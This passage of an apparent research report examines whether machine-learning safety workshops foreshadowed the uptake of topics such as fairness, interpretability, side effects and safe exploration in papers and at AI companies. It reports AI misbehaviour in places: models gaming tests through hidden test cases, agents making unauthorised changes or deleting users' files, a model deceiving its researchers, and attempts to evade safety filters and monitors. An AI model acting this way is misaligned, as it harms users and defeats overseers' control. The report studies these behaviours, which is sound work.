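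Interpretability research has had two waves, and the workshops played a different role in each. Researchers in the first wave developed methods for explaining individual predictions. One well-known method, LIME, makes many small changes to an input, records how the model's prediction changes, and fits a much simpler model to the results. If deleting the word "refund" from an email usually changes the prediction from "complaint" to "enquiry", the explanation will list "refund" as important.

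Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues presented a paper related to LIME at ICML's interpretability workshop in June 2016, then published LIME at the data mining conference KDD in August. Been Kim, who helped organise the workshop, had published an interpretable method with two colleagues in the NIPS main track in 2014. The workshop therefore brought together people who were publishing elsewhere, much as FAT/ML did.

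Interpretability papers became more common in the main track later. NeurIPS accepted between five and seven papers a year with interpretability keywords in their titles from 2016 to 2019, then 19 in 2020. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.4% to 1.0% that year and was still 0.9% in 2022. Explanation methods are therefore a reasonable example of workshops preceding a rise in main-track papers, in this case by about four years. Other causes, including wider use of neural networks in medicine and lending, could also have contributed to the rise over that time.

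The second wave is mechanistic interpretability. Its researchers might identify the parts of a language model that recognise a repeated name, switch those parts off, and check whether the model then makes the expected mistake. Company laboratories did much of the early work and published it online. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described small groups of connected neurons, which they called circuits, in the online journal Distill in March 2020. Anthropic researchers extended the approach to language models in a long web article in December 2021.

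The main tracks accepted mechanistic interpretability papers before the field had its own workshop at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. In 2022 NeurIPS accepted a study by Kevin Meng and colleagues that located where a language model stored particular facts and then edited them. In 2023 ICLR accepted a paper by Neel Nanda and colleagues, with "mechanistic interpretability" in its title, that explained how a small network had learned to do a type of addition. The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop did not meet until July 2024, so its organisers were right to call it a lagging indicator.

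BlackboxNLP, a workshop series on analysing neural networks, began in 2018 at a language technology conference. Some of its subjects overlapped with the later work, so the second wave looks less like a case without workshops if one counts conferences outside machine learning.

Silva and Oduro's figures mainly concern this second wave, because they class research that gives general insight into how models work as safety, but most explanation methods as reliability. Interpretability and understanding papers fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, but rose from about 0.3% to 2.1% of all accepted papers, or from 19 papers to about 417. Few topics in the study grew so much, and the growth was well under way when one of the three main conferences first held a workshop dedicated to the topic.

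### The order for each topic

The answer depends on whether one compares the workshop with a topic's first main-track paper or with the sustained rise in papers, which can come many years later. Fairness had a main-track paper at ICML in 2013, when Richard Zemel and colleagues, including Dwork, proposed a way to represent people's data that hides membership of a protected group. The FAT/ML workshop followed a year later, before the rise in fairness papers. Reward learning appeared even earlier, at ICML in 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published a method for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour.

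| Topic | Early main-track paper | Early workshop | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | ICML, 2013 | NIPS, 2014 | The workshop followed the first papers but led the rise |
| Privacy | NIPS, 2008 | ICML, 2016 | The workshop followed the first papers, and no clear rise came after it |
| Explanation methods | NIPS, 2014 | ICML, 2016 | The workshop followed the first papers but led the rise |
| Mechanistic interpretability | NeurIPS, 2022 | ICML, 2024 | The workshop followed |
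| Adversarial examples | ICLR, 2014 | ICML, 2016 | The workshop followed |
| Reward learning | ICML, 2000 | NIPS, 2016 | The workshop coincided with renewed main-track interest |
| Prompt injection | By 2025 | NeurIPS, 2022 | The workshop led |

In six of these seven cases, researchers had published on the topic in a main track before the workshop. The exception is prompt injection, which got its name in September 2022, months after the deadline for that year's NeurIPS main track. By then, researchers could submit a paper on it only to the conference's workshops.

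## How often workshop presence was followed by adoption

Fairness, interpretability and prompt injection have well-documented histories because many people went on to work on them. Topics that attracted little later interest are harder to trace, but they matter just as much for judging whether workshops predict adoption.

### What a list of successes leaves out

Sorting topics by workshop presence and by outcome gives four groups.

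| | Later adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Had a workshop | A | B |
| Had no workshop | C | D |

The hit rate for workshop topics is A / (A + B), and the rate to compare it with is C / (C + D). Each history of a successful workshop topic adds only to A. With ten such successes, the hit rate would be 91% if one other workshop topic failed, or 10% if 90 others did.

A forecaster also needs to know A / (A + C), the share of adopted topics that had workshops beforehand. The hit rate could be high even if most of the ideas that companies went on to use had no workshop beforehand. D is the hardest group to count, because an idea that never had a workshop and was never adopted may be recorded only in a rejected paper or proposal.

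### Twelve topics at one workshop

A and B can be counted for a small set of topics from the 2019 Safe Machine Learning workshop at ICLR, because the organisers listed them before anyone knew whether they would be adopted. Krakovna lists 12 topics in three groups. Specification, or defining a system's purpose, covered reward hacking, side effects, preference learning and fairness. Robustness covered adaptation, verification, worst-case robustness and safe exploration. Assurance, or watching and controlling a system, covered interpretability, monitoring, privacy and interruptibility. The workshop's ICLR page has the same list without preference learning, which the organisers may have added later.

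These topics shared a day, organisers and a call for papers, so workshop presence can't explain why only some of them were adopted.

No known study has traced what became of the 12 topics, so the codes in the table below are this report's own judgements. A topic counts as adopted in papers if published counts show that it had a clearly larger share of main-track papers in 2025 than in 2020. This is a rougher test than a sustained rise, but few counts cover every year. A topic counts as adopted in practice if OpenAI or Anthropic reported in 2025 or 2026 that it trained a model to deal with the problem, tested for the problem or guarded against it in use. "Not shown" means that the evidence does not meet the rule, though the topic may still have been adopted.

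| Topic | Meaning | In papers | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Scoring well by exploiting flaws in the stated goal | Not shown | Yes |
| Side effects | Doing unnecessary damage while completing a task | Not shown | Yes (doubtful) |
| Preference learning | Learning a goal from human choices | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness | Keeping past prejudice in data out of decisions | Yes (doubtful) | Yes |
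| Adaptation | Coping with changes in the environment | Not shown | Not shown |
| Verification | Checking that a system has a required property | Not shown | Not shown |
| Worst-case robustness | Never failing very badly on any input | Yes | Yes |
| Safe exploration | Avoiding catastrophes while still learning | Not shown | Not shown (doubtful) |
| Interpretability | Understanding how a system works inside | Yes | Yes |
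| Monitoring | Watching whether a system in use performs well | Not shown | Yes |
| Privacy | Not revealing personal data used in training | Not shown (doubtful) | Not shown |
| Interruptibility | Letting people stop the system | Not shown | Yes (doubtful) |

Under these rules, companies adopted eight of the 12 topics (67%), and four of those eight also gained a larger share of main-track papers. The other four of the 12 met neither rule. Reversing the doubtful codes would give six to nine topics adopted in practice and three to five in papers. Fairness is doubtful because the AI Index's counts include two ethics conferences, and privacy is doubtful because the two best sources disagree about its share.

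The total for papers is probably too low because there seem to be no yearly counts for reward hacking, side effects, adaptation, verification or safe exploration. The rule for practice also favours problems that arise in chatbots. It would not count a company that used differential privacy to train a phone keyboard or a carmaker that verified its braking software.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains much of the evidence on practice. The company paid people to choose between answers, ran a standard test for social bias, and examined the model's internals for signs that it had detected it was being graded. It also monitored its own staff's use of the model. Fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions contained attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately.

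One of its tests comes close to the workshop's idea of worst-case robustness. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at planting malicious instructions in each of 40 coding scenarios. When the model reasoned before acting, only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The low average understates how often a persistent attacker would eventually get through.

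Reward hacking has become a practical problem for testers as well as developers. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own, could not give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a single reliable score because the model so often took shortcuts, such as using hidden test cases. Its score was 11.3 hours if METR counted shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

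The 2019 workshop included a paper on reward hacking by Ryan Carey, who tested quantilization. A quantilizing agent picks at random from among its better options instead of always taking the one with the highest score, which is the most likely to exploit a flaw. Carey found that it did better on the true goal than ordinary reinforcement learning in several modified games. Both companies took up the problem of reward hacking, but their published evidence does not show that either used quantilization. No later method has solved the problem either. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned an older set of small safety tests into text and found that current models exploited the flawed rewards without any special training. Further reinforcement learning widened the gap between the visible reward and the hidden safety goal.

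The number of papers on each topic in 2019 predicted adoption slightly better than the list of topics did. Adversarial examples, by far the most common subject, and interpretability, with five papers, later met both rules. Safe reinforcement learning, with three papers, and verification, with two, met neither rule, and nor did privacy. Fairness, which also had few papers, is the exception, but its researchers already had their own conference. With so few topics, this pattern could easily be chance, but it suggests that the papers researchers choose to submit are a better guide than organisers' calls for papers.

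### Side effects

An agent can damage things that its reward doesn't account for. Suppose a robot earns a reward for crossing a room quickly and a vase stands in the way. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they can't list everything a robot might break. Researchers studying side effects looked for a single penalty that would cover unforeseen damage.

Krakovna worked on this problem herself, as lead author of *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). The paper divides the design into choosing a baseline and choosing how to measure departures from it. Either choice can give the agent bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state and the penalty is for anything irreversible, the agent has a reason to stop a person from eating lunch, because the food can't be restored. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted,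 the agent may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward, and put the vase back to be smashed.

Krakovna and her colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that step, and penalised the agent if the action made states harder to reach. This avoided the bad incentives they had identified, though they did not claim a complete solution.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) generalised the idea. Its designers gave the agent some extra goals, which could be random, and penalised any action that changed how well the agent could pursue them. As Overman and Bayati (2026) explain in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the agent maximises

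R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / scale,

where R is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, Qᵢ is the best score the agent could then expect on extra goal i, and a₀ is doing nothing. The scale can be the sum of the Q values after doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot earns 10 points for crossing the room if it knocks over the vase and 9 if it walks around it. Two extra goals are each worth 5 if the robot does nothing, so the scale is 10. Breaking the vase lowers them to 1 and 4, a total change of 5, while walking around it changes them by a total of 0.5. With λ = 1, breaking the vase scores 9.5 and walking around it scores 8.95, so the robot breaks it. With λ = 4, the scores are 8 and 8.8, so the robot walks around it. With λ = 200, both scores are negative, so the robot stays where it is.

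The method includes no rule for choosing λ. Overman and Bayati add that it requires the best achievable score for every extra goal and gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Reachability also takes a lot of computation, because a simple approach must consider every pair of states, and a world with only 1,000 states has a million pairs. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis, reports better progress in larger test worlds using a single extra goal that a program learned.

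Those larger worlds matched a 2019 workshop panel's request for complex tests, such as building in Minecraft without disturbing existing structures. *SafeLife 1.0* introduced such a test in December 2019, though there is no evidence that the panel prompted it. The paper called side effects "a large and unsolved problem". NeurIPS accepted at least two papers on side effects in 2020.

Language-model agents have since revived interest in side effects, mostly in testing for them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) contrasts the earlier work, which penalised agents during training, with the later practice of testing finished models. For example, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and specified which changes the user had authorised. In 15.2% of runs the model made an unauthorised change, such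 as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer.

They also reported unauthorised changes in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, but that figure is misleading. When a request was ambiguous, the model was supposed to ask a question and change nothing, but the scoring program counted the goal as met whatever the model did. On the 156 clear tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included unauthorised changes.

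OpenAI has gone beyond testing and trained a model to avoid a specific side effect. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that earlier coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained the new model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. This reward is narrower than a general penalty on side effects. The card gives the earlier models' behaviour as the reason for the training.

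The problem persisted in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases. The Decoder traced the deletions to a mode without the usual restrictions. The model tried to change a setting for temporary files and wiped the user's home folder instead. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classed the deletions as an AI incident. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions. Companies have clearly adopted the aim of this research, but the adoption code is doubtful because they seem to pursue it with specific training and restrictions rather than the methods of 2018 and 2019.

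Researchers are still adapting those methods. Overman and Bayati replaced the Q values with scores from weaker models acting as overseers, and let λ change during use. λ rises after a violation and falls slightly after a safe action. If the highest acceptable rate of violations is 5%, 19 safe actions cancel the effect of one violation. On programming tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was trying to do harm, and violations stayed close to the chosen rate.

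*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a simpler penalty on agents that could do one another favours that harmed an absent team. The penalty cut the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted overall from 77.5% to 70.5%.

### Safe exploration

Reinforcement learning relies on trial and error, which is harmless in a video game but can wreck a drone that hits walls as it learns. A stated goal of the 2019 workshop was to develop programs that never fail catastrophically, "even at training time".

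One approach gives the program penalties as well as rewards, and trains it to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the expected total penalty below a limit. This is useful but weaker than what the workshop asked for, because a program can stay within an average limit and still cause an occasional disaster, and some methods guarantee the limit only after training.

Another approach starts from actions known to be safe and expands from there. Suppose a drone must stay at least 1 metre from a wall. Its model predicts a distance of 2 metres at a slightly higher speed, give or take 0.5, so even the pessimistic estimate of 1.5 metres is acceptable and the drone may try it. At a much higher speed, the model predicts 1.8 metres, give or take 1.2. The pessimistic estimate is then 0.6 metres, so the drone can't try that speed yet. Data from the first speed may narrow the uncertainty enough to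 allow the second. The safety guarantee depends on how accurately the model estimates its own uncertainty.

Main tracks had accepted work on safe exploration well before 2019. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) cites papers at ICML in 2015 and at NIPS in 2016 and 2017. Research has continued steadily. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites papers at ICML in 2021 and 2024, and *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) cites one at ICLR in 2026. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) covers possible uses in driving, traffic lights, factory control and the treatment of sepsis. Safe exploration therefore looks like an established speciality, but there is no evidence that its share of papers has grown.

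Developers of language models have needed these methods less because their models mostly learn in simulated or isolated settings, where a mistake does little harm. That may be changing. OpenAI paused a large reinforcement learning run in 2026 and reported restarting it on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements. Its protections for models under development, which include stricter isolation and monitoring, serve the same purpose as safe exploration, but they contain the model instead of changing how it chooses what to try.

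Methods in two papers from the 2019 workshop also resemble protections in current products. Zachary Kenton and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise and block actions that would lead to catastrophes, and Anthropic now uses a classifier to block dangerous actions by agents. Vanessa Kosoy studied a program that hands risky decisions to an adviser, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has a section on when the model asks users for confirmation. The resemblance does not show influence, and these protections mainly cover finished models, so safe exploration stays at "not shown", with some doubt.

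### Earlier calls, and an idea they missed

The two calls for *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* in 2016 had shorter lists. Steinhardt's *CfP* (2016) for the ICML workshop named robustness, adaptation and monitoring. Steinhardt's second *CfP* (2016), for the NIPS workshop that December, added value learning, which is close to preference learning, and awareness, a system's ability to recognise when it can't make a reliable prediction. Anthropic now tests its models for overconfidence, so awareness meets the rule for practice. Four of the five topics from 2016 therefore meet it, and adaptation is again the exception. Adaptation remains popular at workshops, and four at NeurIPS in 2026 have the word "continual" in their titles.

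Four of the five topics are also on the 2019 list, so these results are not independent of the 2019 results. Neither call in 2016 named reward hacking, side effects or safe exploration. All three were in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda that Dario Amodei, Steinhardt and others put online that June. Someone who had read the agenda would have learned little from seeing the same topics on the 2019 workshop's list.

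None of the three calls named dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone do things such as make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These evaluations are now a routine part of releasing a large model. For one of its tests, OpenAI had scientists write up 52 laboratory procedures they had used and insert realistic mistakes, then asked GPT-5.3-Codex to find what had gone wrong. Anthropic tests its models for help with chemical and biological weapons and for the ability to automate AI research.

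The first workshop on technical AI governance, in July 2025, covered evaluations, but OpenAI had already introduced a simulated network for testing its models' hacking ability that April. Main-track papers were also a weak predictor, with only 11 on such evaluations in Silva and Oduro's six years of data. The three calls also omitted sandboxes, a widely used protection that isolates an agent from the rest of a computer. Sandboxes came from ordinary software security.

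With these cases, the table for adoption in practice is still incomplete.

| | Adopted in practice | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Named by the 2019 workshop | 8 | 4 |
| Not named | At least 2 | Unknown |

How impressive 67% is depends on how often companies adopted comparable ideas that the workshop did not name, which is unknown. If they adopted half of those ideas, 12 topics picked at random would include eight or more successes about 19% of the time. If they adopted a fifth, that would happen less than 0.1% of the time. Both calculations treat the topics as independent, although one successful product can create a need for several of them at once.

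### How conferences choose workshops

Organisers compete for workshop places, so a topic with a workshop has already passed one test of its appeal. NeurIPS accepted 22% of the valid proposals for 2026. The chairs recruited 353 reviewers, and at least two assessed each proposal. The rules set by Zamzmi and colleagues give a workshop series no credit for having run before, but require its organisers to report how many papers and people it attracted last time. The chairs then decide among themselves instead of adding up scores.

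ICML was more selective and relied on fewer people. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) report that they chose 44 of 247 proposals (18%) without outside reviewers. They first cut the list to about 70 proposals, all of which they thought would have made great workshops, then grouped these by topic and compared similar ones. They acknowledge that some final decisions reflected "our personal taste as scientists".

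Workshop presence is partly a measure of popularity because the chairs prefer topical subjects, but they also limit how many workshops a popular subject gets. At least 60 of the ICML proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and Neu and Paquette accepted only a handful to leave room for other subjects. A topic with dozens of proposals can therefore end up with about as many workshops as a topic with one. The number of proposals would probably be a better early sign of interest than the number of workshops.

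The growth of the programme makes workshop presence an even weaker sign that an idea will be adopted. A conference with 102 workshops has room for most active subjects, so having a workshop distinguishes a topic less than it did in 2016.

### What a proper forecasting test would need

Research on the early signs of new topics offers a partial model. In *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2018), Salatino asked whether a computer could detect a topic before it had a name. He first compared new and established topics in computer science. He found that in the years before a new topic appeared, papers increasingly combined the older subjects it would draw on. This effect was much weaker around established topics.

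He then built a program to find groups of subjects whose links were strengthening, and checked the groups against 1,408 topics that first appeared between 2000 and 2011. For example, a group from 1998 to 2002 that included search engines, metadata and the World Wide Web matched "semantic search", which appeared in 2003. In the program's best years, about 80% of the groups it picked matched a topic that emerged within two years, and the groups covered about 70% of the new topics.

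These figures are a little generous, because a fairly loose resemblance counted as a match and one group matched more than 40 new topics. But Salatino counted the program's false alarms and the topics it missed, which histories of successful workshops leave out. He also suggested that new interdisciplinary workshops might be an early sign of a topic, but did not test this.

A test of workshops could follow the same plan. Researchers would list the topics in each year's workshop calls and decide what counts as adoption before looking at what happened next. They would match each workshop topic with a topic that had no workshop but had a similar number of papers and growth rate. The people who judged adoption should not know which topics had workshops. The researchers would mainly compare forecasts based on paper counts alone with forecasts that also used workshops. If adding workshops did not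 improve the forecasts, the workshops' apparent success at predicting adoption would be due to the popularity of their topics.

Such a test would need many more than 12 topics. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between adoption rates of 60% and 40%, researchers would need nearly 100 topics in each group. Rejected proposals would make a good comparison group, especially the 26 or so that ICML shortlisted in 2026 but rejected mainly for lack of space. If the topics of the 44 accepted workshops later grew faster than those of the 26 rejected ones, that would also be some evidence that the workshops had helped.

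## Whether publication led to use in companies

A topic can be common in main-track papers without changing what companies do. Company documents vary in how strong their evidence of adoption is. A stated policy shows that a company has committed to something, such as checking its models for bias. A routine test is better evidence because it shows that staff carry out the check on each new model. The best evidence is a decision that a test changed, such as a cancelled release.

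### Company surveys and published test results

The broadest evidence about ordinary companies comes from a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the survey to track "responsible AI", which covers safety, fairness, privacy and similar concerns. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about 500 organisations took part between December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents worked on AI governance, risk or investment, and none of the responses came from China.

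The share of organisations without a responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year. These figures cover only stated policies, and they are indirect, because respondents were asked what their policies had achieved and could answer that they had none.

The survey also asked which risks organisations considered relevant and which they were actively reducing. The AI Index labels the two rounds 2024 and 2025.

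| Risk | Relevant, 2024 | Relevant, 2025 | Actively reduced, 2024 | Actively reduced, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 74% | 55% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 66% | 72% | 53% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 60% | 54% | 46% | 44% |
| Unintended actions by AI systems | Not asked | 44% | Not asked | 29% |
| Explainability | 40% | 36% | 26% | 23% |
| Equity and fairness | 34% | 30% | 29% | 22% |

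Only 22% of organisations surveyed in 2025 said they were "actively reducing" fairness risks, down from 29% in the previous round, although the AI Index's count of fairness papers rose by 13% over the same year. Chance would rarely produce a seven-point fall in samples of this size, but a change in who answered could explain the fall. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports that the previous round had over 750 respondents in 38 countries. "Actively reducing" a risk could also mean anything from testing every model to holding one training session.

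Sixty percent of organisations said the European Union's data protection law had influenced their decisions about responsible AI, 43% named its AI Act, and 36% named an international standard for managing AI. Only 12% reported no influence. These answers are consistent with the view that laws drive adoption, but they don't show whether research mattered less, because the question covered only laws and standards. The most common obstacle was a lack of knowledge and training, which 59% mentioned. More conference papers may not help companies whose staff don't know how to apply the existing ones.

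The companies that build the largest models know the research much better, but they seldom publish results that outsiders can compare. Stanford HAI looked for developers' reported results for seven leading models on nine benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run) covering problems such as social bias, misuse and false statements. Developers had reported 5 of the 63 possible results, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had more than two. A year earlier, Reuel's (2025) corresponding table in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* listed 17 results for a different set of seven models, including six each for OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.5.

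Companies may have replaced older benchmarks with their own tests, so the drop does not prove that they tested less. Both editions of the AI Index acknowledge that developers do much of their testing internally. But outsiders have also had less information in other ways. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, rose from 37 to 58 out of 100 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

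System cards describe many of these internal tests. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed the documents for five leading models. OpenAI's GPT-5 documents covered attacks by several outside testing groups, biological and cyber risks, deception, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic's Claude 4.5 documents added investigations of reward hacking and studies of the model's internals. Both companies have reported similar tests for their 2026 models, so the testing is routine and not just a policy. However, each company chooses its own tests and decides what counts as a good result.

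### How developers use model cards

Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed at the fairness conference in 2019, are probably the most widely used idea from that community. Mitchell and colleagues helped to spread the idea by changing jobs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, built the cards into its system after they moved there from Google.

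About 67% of the models on Hugging Face had a model card in 2025, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), and the median card was about 238 words long. Chae and colleagues found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The cards' contents are much less impressive. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) describes a manual check of 500 cards, 96% of which lacked the expected information on bias, risks and limitations. Mamirov and colleagues found that about 60% of 100 cards at least mentioned bias or fairness, though often superficially. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that, in a very small sample of popular models, 12 of 18 cards had sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. The studies sampled different models, and the higher figures include cards that mention the subject only briefly.

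The largest study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), used a program to convert the information on each model's page into a standard inventory. It covered 97,940 models with over 100 downloads each. On average, the program could complete only 19.5% of the model-card portion, which includes limitations and ethical considerations. It found a named dataset for 39% of the models. Such a program can miss information that a developer wrote in ordinary prose, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher.

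Although model cards came out of fairness research, more of the popular ones now mention weapons than bias. Among the 500 popular models, Chae and colleagues found terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in the documentation of 256, and terms related to harmful bias in 183. These are keyword counts, so a vague warning counts as much as a detailed test. Many safety sections gave only vague warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", and didn't explain how anyone had tested the model.

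The amount of safety information depended mainly on which company made the model, and the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. Developers with more users did not document their models more fully, which is some evidence against the view that customers' needs drive adoption. But all 500 models were popular, and across the whole site, popular models are much more likely to have a model card.

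Counts of what model cards contain can't show whether anyone acts on the information. *Learning From the Best* links model popularity most strongly to practical documentation features that help people understand a model, try it out and find related code. Many readers may therefore use model cards as instruction manuals.

A model card can also describe a danger without preventing it. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), which is about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, calls model cards the industry standard for disclosure. It argues that disclosing safeguards helps only if they are required for release, and notes that developers can still release models without any. Disclosure could also help offenders find the least protected models.

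### Frontier safety frameworks and the papers behind them

The largest developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which are plans for handling the most dangerous abilities a model might develop. A framework typically names an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for it. It also sets a threshold at which the company must add protections or withhold the model.

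Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks by the time of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies committed to similar measures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists the dangers covered by those three frameworks as biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or automate AI research. Silva and Oduro find that later frameworks still centre on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

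Very few conference papers deal mainly with these dangers. Silva and Oduro counted only 28 main-track papers from a six-year period on the closest subjects, such as scheming and dangerous-capability evaluations.

The true amount of relevant research is larger, because Silva and Oduro gave each paper only one main topic. A study of how to trick a chatbot into explaining a nerve agent could count as red-teaming, for example. Papers on red-teaming and safeguards, which both help companies stop people from misusing a model, were much more common. Conferences therefore seem to have contributed much more to the protections that frameworks require than to the tests used to decide when a company needs them.

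By contrast, Silva and Oduro counted 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination, but most frameworks don't specify how much discrimination would require a company to act. A model could work much worse for Black users, or reinforce stereotypes on a large scale, without reaching any threshold. They name two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's includes discriminatory results among the harms of ordinary use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also singles out these two for addressing risks in particular fields of use as well as catastrophes.

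The table compares the number of papers on six topics with the evidence that companies use the ideas.

| Topic | Main-track papers, 2020–2025 | Evidence of company use |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 | Some tests for bias, but no threshold in most frontier frameworks |
| Interpretability | 761 | Anthropic studies its models' internals before release |
| Red-teaming | 422 | Routine tests by company staff and outsiders |
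| Documentation and transparency | 93 | Cards for most models on Hugging Face, usually short |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | Routine tests at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | Central to frontier frameworks and routine before major releases |

Ranking these topics by number of papers would have underestimated the adoption of at least two of them. Dangerous-capability evaluations had the fewest papers, but the largest developers now build their release plans around them. Corrigibility also reached company rules despite having few papers.

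But the frameworks are stated policies, and a company can usually rewrite its own. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that companies were publishing and updating frameworks but that these had "weak teeth". The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it is likely to be a demanding judge. The index also noted that the updates came as American and European legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the law is influencing the frameworks too.

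### Routes into practice that bypass conferences

Companies do much of the relevant research themselves, as OpenAI did with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In March 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities" as a preprint, without waiting for a conference to review it. The company published its first safety framework two months later. Google DeepMind was both developing the tests and writing the policy, so it did not need to learn about the tests from a conference.

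Krakovna, one of Phuong's co-authors, had helped organise the 2019 Safe Machine Learning workshop, which did not include such evaluations in its list of topics. Someone relying on that list would have missed the idea, but might have noticed it by following the organisers' later work.

Safety ideas can also reach companies through governments. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes after a summit in November 2023, and a year later they published a joint test of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. Government guidance also reaches companies that don't build models. In the McKinsey survey, 33% of organisations named a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as an influence.

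Some companies also let independent evaluators examine their work. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. That month it also reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An academic could hardly do this work without the company's permission, and much of the detail would be too sensitive to publish.

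Reuel pointed out that outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research assess only selected models and that few other researchers can check their findings. Conference referees would at least ask for enough detail to judge the method. But a company that releases several models a year can't wait months for their reviews, and an evaluator with access to an unreleased model can find a problem while there is still time to fix it.

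### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest recent case of alignment testing changing a decision is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cited The New York Times for the same explanation, that the model fell short of safety standards.

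*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Alignment researchers had discussed such problems for years. These faults mattered especially because OpenAI expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

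This is much better evidence of adoption than a policy or a routine test, because OpenAI gave up a planned product. It doesn't show that conference papers led to the decision. The tests were internal, so outsiders can't trace them to particular publications, and very few main-track papers focused on scheming and deception. Papers on alignment training may have helped OpenAI's staff recognise or understand the faults, but the company had also done its own work on the subject since at least 2017.

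OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel. Few customers would want an agent that misleads them and opens applications without permission. The company also lost less by canceling because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

A single cancellation can't show how often tests change decisions. When a company releases a model after testing, outsiders usually can't tell whether the model passed easily, staff fixed a serious fault first, or managers accepted a bad result. A record of each planned release, the standard it had to meet and any delay would be better evidence than a longer system card.

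### Fairness in hiring, credit and advertising

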